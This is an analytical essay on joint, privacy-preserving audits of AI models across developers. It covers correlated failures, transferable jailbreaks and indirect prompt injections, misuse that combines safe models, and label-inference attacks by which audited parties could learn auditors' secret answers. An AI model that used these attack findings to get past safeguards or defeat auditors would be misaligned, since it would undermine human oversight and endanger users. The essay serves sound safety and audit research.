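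Matching accounts is harder here than matching customers of the bank and the shop, who had no reason to hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers who spread their traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts, on Anthropic's service and on other companies' cloud platforms. If each account has a different phone number and payment card, private set intersection will find no match between them. The method would work best on careless attackers and on ordinary customers, whose privacy the developers would give up for little benefit.

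Labels would also be limited to the misuse that each developer has already caught, so the joint model would learn from cases that existing methods can find.

### Predicting the row or judging the column

VFL predicts something about a row, such as whether Ana, a customer of both the bank and the shop, will buy a product. The prediction doesn't assess the two companies that supply the columns, whereas an audit is supposed to reach a verdict on the developer, which supplies one of them.

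In a hypothetical example of design B, an auditor gives four requests to three models and records whether each model refuses. The auditor also labels each request as dangerous or not and keeps these labels secret.

| Request | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Yes |
| 2 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Yes |
| 3 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | No |
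| 4 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | No |

Model 1 behaves perfectly, model 2 does the opposite of what it should, and model 3 refuses everything. If the parties trained a top model on this table, it could predict the label perfectly from model 1 alone, or from model 2 alone by giving that column a negative weight. The best and worst models would therefore be equally useful for prediction, and model 3 would be useless because its column never varies, even though it never answered a dangerous request. The auditor could learn what it needs by counting the dangerous requests each model answered. Models 1 and 3 answered none, and model 2 answered two.

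The parties could instead use the property of the model as the label, but then each model supplies only one example. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Each model has only one gap, so they had to create 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps, 1,155 of which they used for training. Frontier developers have far fewer models to offer.

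This arrangement also swaps the table's rows and columns, so each row is a model and each column holds the results on one test question. Every developer has the same columns but different rows, which makes this horizontal federated learning.

Design A partly avoids the mismatch. Whether a reply is a lie is a property of that reply, so the probe is doing what VFL is meant to do. But the reply comes from the developer's product, which gives the developer a reason to influence the result. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model is safe, because a model whose lies are easy to detect may still lie often. To find out how often it lies, the auditor has to count lies over many ordinary conversations.

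Only design C fits VFL properly, because misuse is a property of the account and the developers are using their records to learn about somebody else. They may still have reasons to leave things out, such as protecting a large customer or avoiding embarrassment, but these are weaker than the incentive to hide a flaw in a product under test. However, design C monitors users and does not audit models. If the auditor used the results to determine which developer had let the most misuse through, it would again be evaluating the developers that supply the data.

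### The developer sees the question

VFL also assumes that the parties can know which row they are working on. To compute an embedding for Ana, the bank has to look up her record. Sun and Yang's matching method hides whether the other company has Ana as a customer, but the bank still knows that it is processing her record. When an encrypted identifier comes up in training, each company checks whether it belongs to one of its own customers.

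The bank learns nothing new from knowing that the row is Ana's, since it already had her details. In designs A and B, however, the row is the prompt. Unlike the bank's column, which existed before the protocol began, a developer's column does not exist until somebody runs the questions through the model. Replacing the questions with numbers would not help, because a model can't answer "question 17" without its text.

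The developer sees the auditor's test, as it does in the ordinary audits that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Some developers offer to keep no record of what certain customers send. It is unclear whether they extend this offer to auditors or whether an auditor could verify it, and VFL does not resolve either question.

A developer that sees the question may also be able to infer the label. In the lie-detection experiment, the model's input included the instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues withheld that instruction from their probes, but a developer running the same test would have seen it and could have worked out most of the labels. The labels in design A are secret only if they depend on something that the prompt and reply don't show, such as an unpublished laboratory result.

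An auditor can limit the damage from exposing its questions by writing new ones for each audit, or by mixing the important ones with many others. Hiding the questions completely requires running the model differently. Google did this in a pilot by running a small Gemini model in a secure enclave, which is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's owner (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

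Design C mostly avoids this problem because each row is an account that each developer already knows about, and the conversations stay where they are. But the developers learn which customers they have in common unless they use a method such as Sun and Yang's.

### Scoring without training

Joint training means adjusting a model's weights using several parties' data. Many audits only need joint scoring, in which the parties apply a rule they have already chosen to results from models that don't change. In design B, let m be 1 if model k fails on prompt i and 0 if it passes. The number of failures for each model is

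Sₖ = Σᵢ mᵢₖ

Each developer can calculate this from its own column. The number of prompts on which at least one model fails is

U = Σᵢ [1 − Πₖ(1 − mᵢₖ)]

The product is 1 only when every model passes, so the bracket adds 1 for each prompt that at least one model fails. In the earlier example of three models that each fail on 50 of 1,000 requests, U is 50 if they all fail on the same requests and 150 if no two fail on the same one. The parties have to line up their rows to calculate U, but they still have no weights to train. Joint training is worth considering only when nobody can write down the rule, such as which activations distinguish a lie or which pattern of requests indicates misuse.

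Several systems already do the simpler job of scoring each model separately. In *DEP* (2026), a protocol for decentralised evaluation, the benchmark's server holds the correct answers and the scoring rule. The person running the test submits a model's outputs and gets back a result. *DEP* reports a test of 12 language models on 10 benchmarks in January 2026. The protocol protects the answers but not the questions, which still have to reach the model. *TRUCE* (2024) classifies such arrangements by whom the parties trust. They can send the questions to the model's owner if they trust that owner, or send the model to the benchmark's owner if they trust that one.

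Joint scoring can also work on encrypted data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes a service that checks the actions of AI agents (models that use software tools) without reading the actions. The user's system turns each proposed action into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The service calculates a score from the encrypted list, and the user's system decrypts the score and decides whether to allow the action. This resembles prediction in VFL, but the parties don't train anything together.

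A total may be enough when several auditors test one model. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, consider auditors such as hospitals and employers, each with sensitive test cases that it can't show the others. They want to measure the gap between how often a model gives a positive decision to people in group A and in group B. Each auditor sends only four counts: its A cases, the positive decisions among them, and the same two numbers for B. If capital letters stand for the numbers of cases and small letters for the positive decisions, the gap is

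Σa/ΣA − Σb/ΣB

Combining the auditors' counts gives the same answer that a single auditor would get from all the test cases. Averaging the gaps that each auditor finds between groups can give a very different result. Suppose one auditor has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, and the model outputs "yes" for 80% of the cases in each group. A second auditor has 10 cases from A and 90 from B, and the model outputs "yes" for 20% of the cases in each group. Both auditors find no gap, but the combined counts give 74% for group A and 26% for group B.

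These auditors hold different rows for the same model, so the split is horizontal. The method still avoids the mismatch between rows and columns, because adding up counts gives a verdict on the model directly.

The auditors' counts must be honest, though. In one test, Biswas and colleagues found that two dishonest auditors working alongside 20 honest ones could make an unfair model look fair by inventing counts. The researchers reduced this risk by spreading the audit over many rounds, limiting the queries in each, and giving less weight to auditors whose latest counts didn't fit their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair.

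That defence would do little for design B. It catches auditors who keep changing their counts to cancel out everyone else's, but a developer can hide its own model's failures by misreporting them the same way every round, and its figures will look consistent.

Closer cooperation doesn't always improve an audit. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), auditors examined different attributes of the same model and shared information. As the number of auditors grew, extensive coordination of their queries sometimes made the results less accurate.

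### Joint answers from separate models

Federated inference is closer to design B than VFL is. In federated inference, several organisations keep their own finished models and use them together to answer a query, without further training. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (Hashimoto, Nishio et al., 2026) describes the usual form, in which every participant receives the same input and returns a prediction, and someone combines the predictions. Design B has the same structure, except that the auditor compares the predictions instead of combining them.

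Hashimoto and colleagues also wanted to avoid sharing the input. In their system, the participant with a private image runs it through the first part of its own model and translates the result into a common format. Each of the other participants feeds this into an extra output layer that it has trained to imitate its own model's predictions. The system worked better than a single model on two standard image datasets. An auditor could hide its questions this way, but it would have to supply its own model to process them, and the answers would come from the added layers instead of the developers' full models. The test could therefore miss faults in the models that customers use.

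*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. The model owners must not see the query, the weights must stay private, and nobody may see the individual models' predictions or intermediate results in readable form. Only the combined answer is revealed. An ordinary version of design B does not meet this definition, because the developers read the prompts and the auditor reads each model's results.

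Seo and colleagues use secure multi-party computation to meet their own conditions. They split every model and query into random-looking shares that add up to the original numbers, and spread the shares over several servers. No server can read a model or query from its share, but together the servers can calculate the combined answer. This would keep developers from seeing the test, if it could be made to work at the size of frontier models.

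The combined answer is the wrong output for an audit, because a vote among three models can be correct even when one of them fails badly. The servers would have to replace the vote with a scoring rule and release either each model's number of failures or the number of prompts on which any model failed. The definition allows this, since the parties can choose what final output to calculate. But the auditor could no longer read the answers behind a bad score, which is often how auditors find out what went wrong.

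## What would a joint audit show that separate audits miss?

Suppose three developers each test their own model on the same 1,000 dangerous requests, and each reports 100 failures. The number of requests on which all three models fail could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the failures were independent, so that one model's failure on a request didn't change the others' chance of failing on it, all three would fail on about one request (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). To find the true number, someone has to compare the three sets of results request by request.

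Comparing the models two at a time isn't enough. In each row below, every model fails on 100 requests.

| How the failures fall | All three fail | Exactly two fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same requests | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Independently (on average) | 1 | 27 | 271 |
| Each pair shares a different 10 | 0 | 30 | 270 |
| All three share the same 10 | 10 | 0 | 280 |
| No overlap | 0 | 0 | 300 |

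An auditor who compares any two of the three models finds 10 shared failures, whether each pair shares a different 10 or all three share the same 10. But the number of requests that all three models fail on is 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result that failure rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often every model fails at once. If each auditor saw only two developers' models, the number of failures common to all three would therefore remain unknown unless the auditors combined their records.

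For a single pair of models, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation between the separate failure rates, p₁ and p₂, and the rate at which both fail:

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they coincide exactly. If both failure rates are 10%, the formula gives a shared failure rate of 1% + 9% × ρ. That is 10 shared failures in 1,000 when ρ is 0, 55 when it is 0.5 and 100 when it is 1. Separate audits measure p₁ and p₂ but not ρ.

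A company that uses one model to check another needs ρ to be low, because a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that layered safety systems depend on this too, because they assume that their layers fail under different conditions. A low ρ also helps customers who switch models after a bad answer, but it helps an attacker with accounts at several companies as well.

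### How often models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one of its datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

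The 60% figure measures how similar two models' errors are when both get a question wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, which could be rarely even if they chose the same wrong option every time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items, deciding for each whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges, 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

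n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

*SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 judge configurations for labelling products and gets about 2.6 votes. However, Kohli's 51 shared errors may include some defensible answers, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 families on competition mathematics, where answers are easier to check. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. Because 17 is a small number of cases, Chen's 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so an auditor who finds a universal failure should check the key first.

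Correlations can also exaggerate how similar models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an unexpected event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw.

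In some tasks, when one model fails on an input, the others usually do not. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines four models' English translations of Pali texts and finds 150 passages where at least one translation had a major error. Only one model made a major error in 132 of these passages, and all four models made one in none of them. However, the researchers judged only 278 of the 600 translations of these passages, choosing those that differed most from the others or from reference versions, so they may have missed some shared errors.

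The closest real counterpart to the example of three models and 1,000 requests is *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), which tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all new at the time, on 480 adversarial prompts in English and Hausa. The models gave unsafe answers to 61.9%, 73.3% and 59.2% of the prompts, respectively. Based on those rates alone, anywhere from 0 to 284 prompts could have drawn unsafe answers from all three models. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 129, but the actual number was 200.

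Two features of the study may have increased the overlap. The 480 prompts were eight versions each of 60 basic requests, and some versions were harder for every model to refuse. A single AI judge also scored most of the answers, so any mistake it made consistently would have counted as a shared failure. Even so, the three companies' separate results would not have shown that two prompts in five worked on models from all three.

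### Different developers, similar mistakes

An obvious remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from five families. Each pair judged the same statements, and the researchers counted the false ones both models accepted. The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations to judge the statements.

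With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their family. A company choosing a model to check its own would therefore need a measurement of how often both accept the same false statements, because the developer's name is a poor guide to this.

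Reading activations didn't make the errors more independent either. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers. With probes, the share of false statements that both members of a pair accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Adding a probe to each developer's model may therefore make an auditor's checks more accurate without making them independent.

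Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some of the overlap without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of contradictory statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. Up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved a rate of at least 11%. An audit could measure part of the overlap this way without exposing secret answers. The method misses consistent errors, because a model that accepts only the false statement doesn't contradict itself.

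### Attacks that work on several developers' models

Failures can also spread between models when an attacker reuses a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as an email or a web page. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

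The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Separate reports would have shown that Opus rarely failed, but not that the attacks that beat it were also a serious threat to its competitors. Developers therefore most need the findings of whichever developer has the strongest model.

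These transfer rates may be too high, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, with rounds up to August 2026. Repetition is useful because attacks and models change quickly.

It is hard to predict which attacks will transfer from one model to another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that whether a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on a second model depended on how strong it was against the first and how similarly the two models represented prompts internally. Measuring that similarity between two closed models would require combining activations from both developers. A joint audit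 could use these activations, which testing through a public interface doesn't provide.

A lab could know how a rival trained its model and still not know which jailbreaks work on it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models, gave two copies of each the same safety training, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They measured how often each prompt worked on each model and compared the results between models.

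| What two models had in common | Correlation between their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The same original training run | 0.98 |
| The same training data, but separate runs | 0.81 |
| Different data and separate runs | 0.78 |

Repeating the training with a different random starting point and data order changed which jailbreaks worked, and using different data added little further change. The same attack template was the most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. But the correlation of 0.78 is still high, so the models shared most of their weak points. These models had only a billion weights each and received the same safety training, whereas frontier models are far larger and their developers train them for safety in different ways. The overlap between commercial models could be higher or lower, and nobody can work it out from a description of how they were made.

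### Misuse spread over several services

Two models can each pass a safety test and still be dangerous together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this with 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The stronger model did the difficult but harmless part of each task, and a weaker one with fewer safeguards did the easy, harmful part. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither succeeded in much more than 3% alone. The gain was smaller with some weaker models, such as Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24% of cases alone and 50% with Claude's help.

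These models are now old, and the results were judged by GPT-4 rather than security experts. But the problem doesn't depend on any particular model, because the stronger model never receives a request it should refuse. Sending the same prompts to several models, as in design B, would also miss the problem. An auditor would have to pass one model's output to another and judge the final result.

Records of user accounts (design C) would help only if both developers had records. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are open-weight models, so an attacker can run them on a private computer. The stronger model's developer would then see ordinary programming questions, and no other company would have records of how the attacker used the open-weight model.

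Jones and colleagues show that combining models works, but they don't measure how often attackers do it. Evidence from real cases is harder to interpret. Anthropic's April 2025 threat report, cited in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), describes influence networks that operated for several clients across platforms, but a campaign can run on many social networks while using only one developer's model. The resellers that Anthropic found on several companies' platforms are a clearer case of activity that spans developers.

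Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about attackers, which can help in such cases, but a member has to recognise an attacker before it can share anything. If an account looks only slightly suspicious to each of three companies, it might go unreported. A joint classifier could in principle combine the three weak signals, and banks have tested a similar idea.

### What joined data added in financial crime

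Money launderers often use several banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the scheme, as *Towards Federated Graph Learning for Collaborative Financial Crimes Detection* (2019) explains. Privacy rules and competition make it hard for banks to pool their records. The American and British governments therefore included financial crime in a prize contest for privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs. The organisers wanted methods that would also work in other fields where several organisations hold the data, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *PETs Prize Challenges Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief 1* (2022).

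The contest used data from Swift, which carries payment messages between banks. The data was synthetic, generated by computer to resemble real payments. A payment network held the details of each transaction, and the banks held their customers' correct names and addresses, along with a flag showing, for instance, whether an account was under monitoring or suspended. The task was to predict which payments were anomalous.

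Asif, Min and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, describe the entry that won first prize in the United States:

1. The banks agree on a secret key and use it to turn the details of every account in good standing into a code.
2. Each bank enters its codes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether a code is probably on the list but can't be read back as a list of accounts. The payment network merges the banks' tables.
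3. For each payment, the network asks a bank to encode the account details that the sender gave, then looks for the codes in the merged table.
4. The network adds a column to its own data showing whether there is a problem with the sender's account, the recipient's, both or neither. It then trains a classifier by itself.

Asif and colleagues scored the classifier by average precision, which is 1 if it ranks every anomalous payment above every normal one. A random ranking would score about 0.01, because 1% of the three million payments were anomalous. The payment network's data alone gave 0.91, and adding the banks' information raised the score to about 0.97. The private version did almost as well as one that pooled all the data, and it took less than 20 minutes to run with four banks.

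This comparison fairly measures the gain from extra columns, because the payments were the same in both cases. But whoever generated the data decided how closely the banks' flags matched the anomalies, and real flags might be less informative. The gain came from joining the data, not from joint training, since the network trained its classifier alone once it had the extra column.

*Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), which shared first prize in Britain, is closer to ordinary VFL. It used SecureBoost, an encrypted method for building decision trees, to train a model between the payment network and a third party that collected the banks' flags. The banks added random noise to the flags before sending them. One of the new columns, which neither party could have produced alone, recorded whether the network's and the bank's customer details disagreed. Average precision ranged from 0.47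 to 0.65 depending on the settings, but the team did not try to maximise accuracy, so its scores are not comparable with those of Asif and colleagues.

Swift later ran its own trial with 13 financial institutions and 10 million synthetic transactions. The jointly trained model was twice as effective at spotting known fraud as one trained on a single bank's data, according to RegTech Analyst's *Swift pilots AI model to cut cross-border fraud*. That comparison is weaker evidence about VFL, because a model trained on 13 institutions' data may improve just from having more transactions, even if no institution contributes a new kind of information.

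In the financial trials, each bank could add its facts to a common record, because a payment identifies both accounts and passes through a network that both banks use. Even with such a record, NIST, the American standards agency, warns that differences in how organisations define their data can seriously reduce the accuracy of matching in fraud detection. AI developers would lack a common record, because no company sees all of a user's conversations with every developer's models. The nearest equivalent is a service such as OpenRouter, which gives its customers access to many developers' models but sees only the requests that pass through it.

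### When one trusted auditor is enough

Anyone with access to every model could calculate the overlaps described above without a special protocol. Chen did so alone through OpenRouter, and the reported experiments cost about $270. Dziemian and colleagues used a similar arrangement for prompt injection. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government AI institutes received the full set.

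Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with a trusted third party. To prove that their fraud detector was private, Asif and colleagues imagined a third party that received everyone's data, did the calculation and returned only the agreed results. They then showed that participants following the real protocol would learn no more than in the imagined case, apart from leaks listed in advance. By this standard, a joint protocol can make a trusted auditor unnecessary, but it can't discover anything that such an auditor would miss with the same data.

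One auditor is therefore enough when the models are already on sale, the audit needs only their answers, and everyone accepts that the auditor will see all the results. Most of design B meets these conditions. Developers could even keep their separate auditors if the auditors all used the same numbered prompts and sent a list of passes and failures to someone who could compare them.

The case for a protocol is stronger when the audit needs logits or activations from unreleased models. A developer might show these to its own auditor but not to one that also works for its rivals, and an auditor that held them for the whole industry would be a target for theft. Even pass/fail results can reveal information about a model. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a model's results on 50 random jailbreak prompts were enough to identify its original training run 98% of the time.

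The combined results are dangerous too, because a list of prompts that defeat every model would be more useful to an attacker than any single developer's list. A protocol could release only the number of shared failures and never assemble the list. But the developers would then know they had a common weakness without knowing which prompts exposed it, so they would probably still want someone they trusted to examine those prompts.

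Design C demands the most of a trusted auditor, who would have to hold records of what millions of people had asked several companies' models. Nearly all of those people would have done nothing wrong. Developers and their customers have good reason to refuse to allow this, even if they trust the auditor with everything else.

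## Can developers learn the auditor's secret answers?

In ordinary VFL, the label party keeps its labels private but sends each feature party gradients computed from them. A feature party can sometimes infer the labels from these gradients, an attack called label inference. In an audit, the labels are the auditor's answers, such as which of a model's replies were lies, and the developer has a reason to want them.

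### The sign of the gradient

In the simplest case, the developer can identify the correct answer by finding the negative number among the gradients the auditor returns. Suppose a question has four options, and the auditor adds up the logits that the parties send and converts the totals into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a wrong option is its predicted probability, and the gradient for the correct option is its probability minus 1. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second option is correct, the auditor returns 0.5, −0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

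Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this the direct attack in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. They tested it on six datasets, including images, text and advertising records. It recovered every training label in all six, one of which had 100 classes.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* that the attack works only if there is no trainable top model between the developer's numbers and the final probabilities. A top model multiplies the gradient by weights that the developer doesn't know. The attack also can't recover labels for new rows, because the label party sends gradients only during training.

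### Length and direction

When there are only two classes, a top model isn't enough protection. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, found two ways for an honest-but-curious feature party to recover the labels. Both start from the formula for the gradient that the label party returns for one row:

g = (ŷ − y) × ∂z/∂h

The part in brackets is the prediction minus the label, and the last term measures how the logit z responds to each number in the embedding h.

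One attack guesses labels from the length of the gradient g. The last term is about equally long for both labels, so differences in length come mostly from the error, ŷ − y. That error is usually larger when the label is 1, at least in problems such as predicting purchases. People with no interest in a product almost never buy it, but interested people buy it only some of the time, so the model is less sure about buyers and their gradients tend to be longer.

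The other attack uses the gradients' direction. In the networks that Li and colleagues trained, the last term pointed in roughly the same direction for every row. The error is negative if the label is 1 and positive if it is 0, so gradients for the two labels point in roughly opposite directions. The attacker can sort the gradients into two groups and use general knowledge to work out which label each group has. In medical data, for instance, the smaller group is probably the people with the disease.

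Li and colleagues scored the attacks by AUC, as Goyal and colleagues did for their lie-detecting probes. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On a dataset of online advertisements, the attack using gradient length scored above 0.9 throughout training. The attack using gradient direction scored 1 when the attacker had the gradient of one row it knew was labeled 1.

Design A, in which an auditor trains a probe on one developer's model, would be even easier to attack. If the developer adds a trainable layer to compress its activations, the auditor returns the gradient (ŷ − y)u for each reply, where u is the probe's list of weights. Since u is the same for every reply, all gradients in a round lie on one line. In this invented example, u is (2, −1).

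| Reply | Auditor's secret label | Probe's estimate that it is a lie | Gradient returned | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lie | 0.3 | (−1.4, 0.7) | 1.57 |
| 2 | Honest | 0.2 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.45 |
| 3 | Honest | 0.4 | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.89 |
| 4 | Honest | 0.1 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.22 |

The developer sees only the fourth column but can work out the fifth. It doesn't know u, but it can see that the gradient for reply 1 points the opposite way from the others. If it also knows that lies are in the minority, or knows any one label, it can infer all four.

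### Noise shaped to hide the label

The obvious defence is to add random noise to the gradients. Differential privacy is the standard way to do this, but Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit VFL because it works by hiding whether any one person's record contributed to a combined result. In VFL, both parties already know which rows are in each batch. The label party also can't average or shuffle the gradients before sending them, because the feature party needs each row's own gradient to update its weights.

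The label party could instead flip some of its labels at random before training. The developer could then never be sure that a label it recovered was correct, but the probe would train on some wrong labels.

Li and colleagues' own defence, Marvell, adds noise designed to make the gradients for the two labels look alike. They measure how far apart the two sets of gradients are by a number ε, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between them in both directions. It is zero if the sets are statistically identical. They prove that if ε is below 4, no method of scoring individual gradients can have an AUC higher than

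1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8

If ε is 1, the limit is 0.875. To keep every such attack below 0.6, ε has to be about 0.04, so the two sets must be almost indistinguishable.

The direction of the noise matters as much as the amount. In a test on images of skin lesions, each gradient had 1,600 numbers, but the gradients for the two labels differed mostly along one line. Noise spread evenly in all directions therefore did little to hide the labels, and the direction attack still scored above 0.9 even with a great deal of it. Marvell concentrates its noise along the line that separates the labels. At the strongest setting reported for this test, it brought both attacks down to about 0.5.

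More noise also slows training and can make the final model less accurate. Marvell's guarantee covers one gradient at a time, but training usually goes through the same rows many times. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could combine gradients for the same row from different rounds. Since the noise averages out to zero, a developer who could combine them could cancel some of it. An auditor with only a few thousand labelled replies would probably have to reuse them, so the guarantee would need to cover repeated use before an audit could rely on Marvell.

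### Starting from a few known labels

A developer can also ignore the returned gradients and infer the labels using its own bottom model, which training has made better at predicting them. In Fu and colleagues' passive attack, the feature party follows the protocol until training ends. It then adds a few new layers to its bottom model and trains the extended model on a small number of examples whose labels it knows.

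A test of this attack used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave the attacker the left half of each picture. With 40 known labels, the attacker recovered 80.2% of the 50,000 training labels. The same attack with an untrained bottom model recovered 17.0%. With 10 known labels, the figures were 65.5% and 11.6%. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from what the bottom model had learned in joint training.

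In the active attack, the feature party also exaggerates the updates to its own bottom model during training. The top model then relies more on that party's embeddings, which come to carry more information about the labels. This raised label recovery on CIFAR-10 to 84.8%. The joint model's accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.4%, a drop that a label party could easily miss.

Adding participants gives some protection, because each holds a smaller share of the features. On a set of breast-tissue images, the active attack scored above 0.7 (where 1 is perfect) with up to eight participants, but only 0.64 with ten. The score rose to 0.76 when the attacker added two features that overlapped with other participants' data.

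Fu and colleagues tried four defences that add noise to the gradients, round them or send only some of them. One cut the direct attack's success from 100% to 39% without harming the joint model. Against the other two attacks, every defence that worked seriously harmed the joint model. Rounding, the most promising, reduced the active attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 25% but also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 60%.

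*LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later defence that protects both the gradients and the bottom model. The label party trains on softened labels, replaces the true gradients with similar artificial ones, and watches for suspicious updates. This cut the success of all three attacks by 30–60%. That may be enough for a bank that wants to make its labels less useful to a partner, but in an audit, developers would still learn many of the auditor's answers.

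In design A, a developer with some labelled examples might be able to guess the auditor's labels without using the joint protocol, and no change to the protocol can prevent this. The developer already has the prompts, the replies and its model's full activations, so it could train a probe on lies it had labelled itself. Goyal and colleagues' similar probes worked well with only 100 labelled transcripts.

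### Recovering labels from encrypted gradients

Encryption can hide the gradient for each row, as in Hardy and colleagues' early VFL system. But the feature party still has to update its own weights, so it receives the average gradient for the batch unencrypted. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that this average can be enough to recover every label.

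Suppose a batch has two rows, and the developer's last layer takes in two numbers for each: (1, 2) for the first row and (3, 1) for the second. The developer doesn't know the errors e₁ and e₂, which are the predictions minus the labels. But it knows the size of the batch, so it can turn the average gradient into a total. If the total is (0.3, −0.9), then

1 × e₁ + 3 × e₂ = 0.3

2 × e₁ + 1 × e₂ = −0.9

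The only solution is e₁ = −0.6 and e₂ = 0.3. The first error is negative and the second is positive, so the first label is 1 and the second label is 0.

Each input to the layer gives the developer one equation, and each row in the batch adds one unknown. Liu, Zou and colleagues prove that, without a trainable top model, a feature party can recover every label if the batch has no more rows than the layer has inputs and the equations are independent.

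This is a poor fit for design A, where the layer's inputs are activations. In a large language model, each layer's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, and Goyal and colleagues had only about 5,000 transcripts for each model. An auditor could put thousands of replies into one batch and still not hide their labels. The probe's unknown weights wouldn't hide them either, because they scale every error by the same amount, so the replies would still separate into two groups.

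Labels are harder to solve for exactly in larger batches, but the attacker can still estimate them. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' method, the attacker starts with random labels and adjusts them until they would produce the gradient it received. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 97.7% of the labels in batches of 128 and 89.3% in batches of 2,048, without the attacker knowing any labels beforehand.

Their proposed defence disguises the labels before training. The label party might turn "dog" into an even mixture of "dog" and "cat", then translate the model's predictions back. This protected against the batch attack better than ordinary noise did. But an attacker with a few true labels can learn the translation, so the researchers suggest combining it with other defences.

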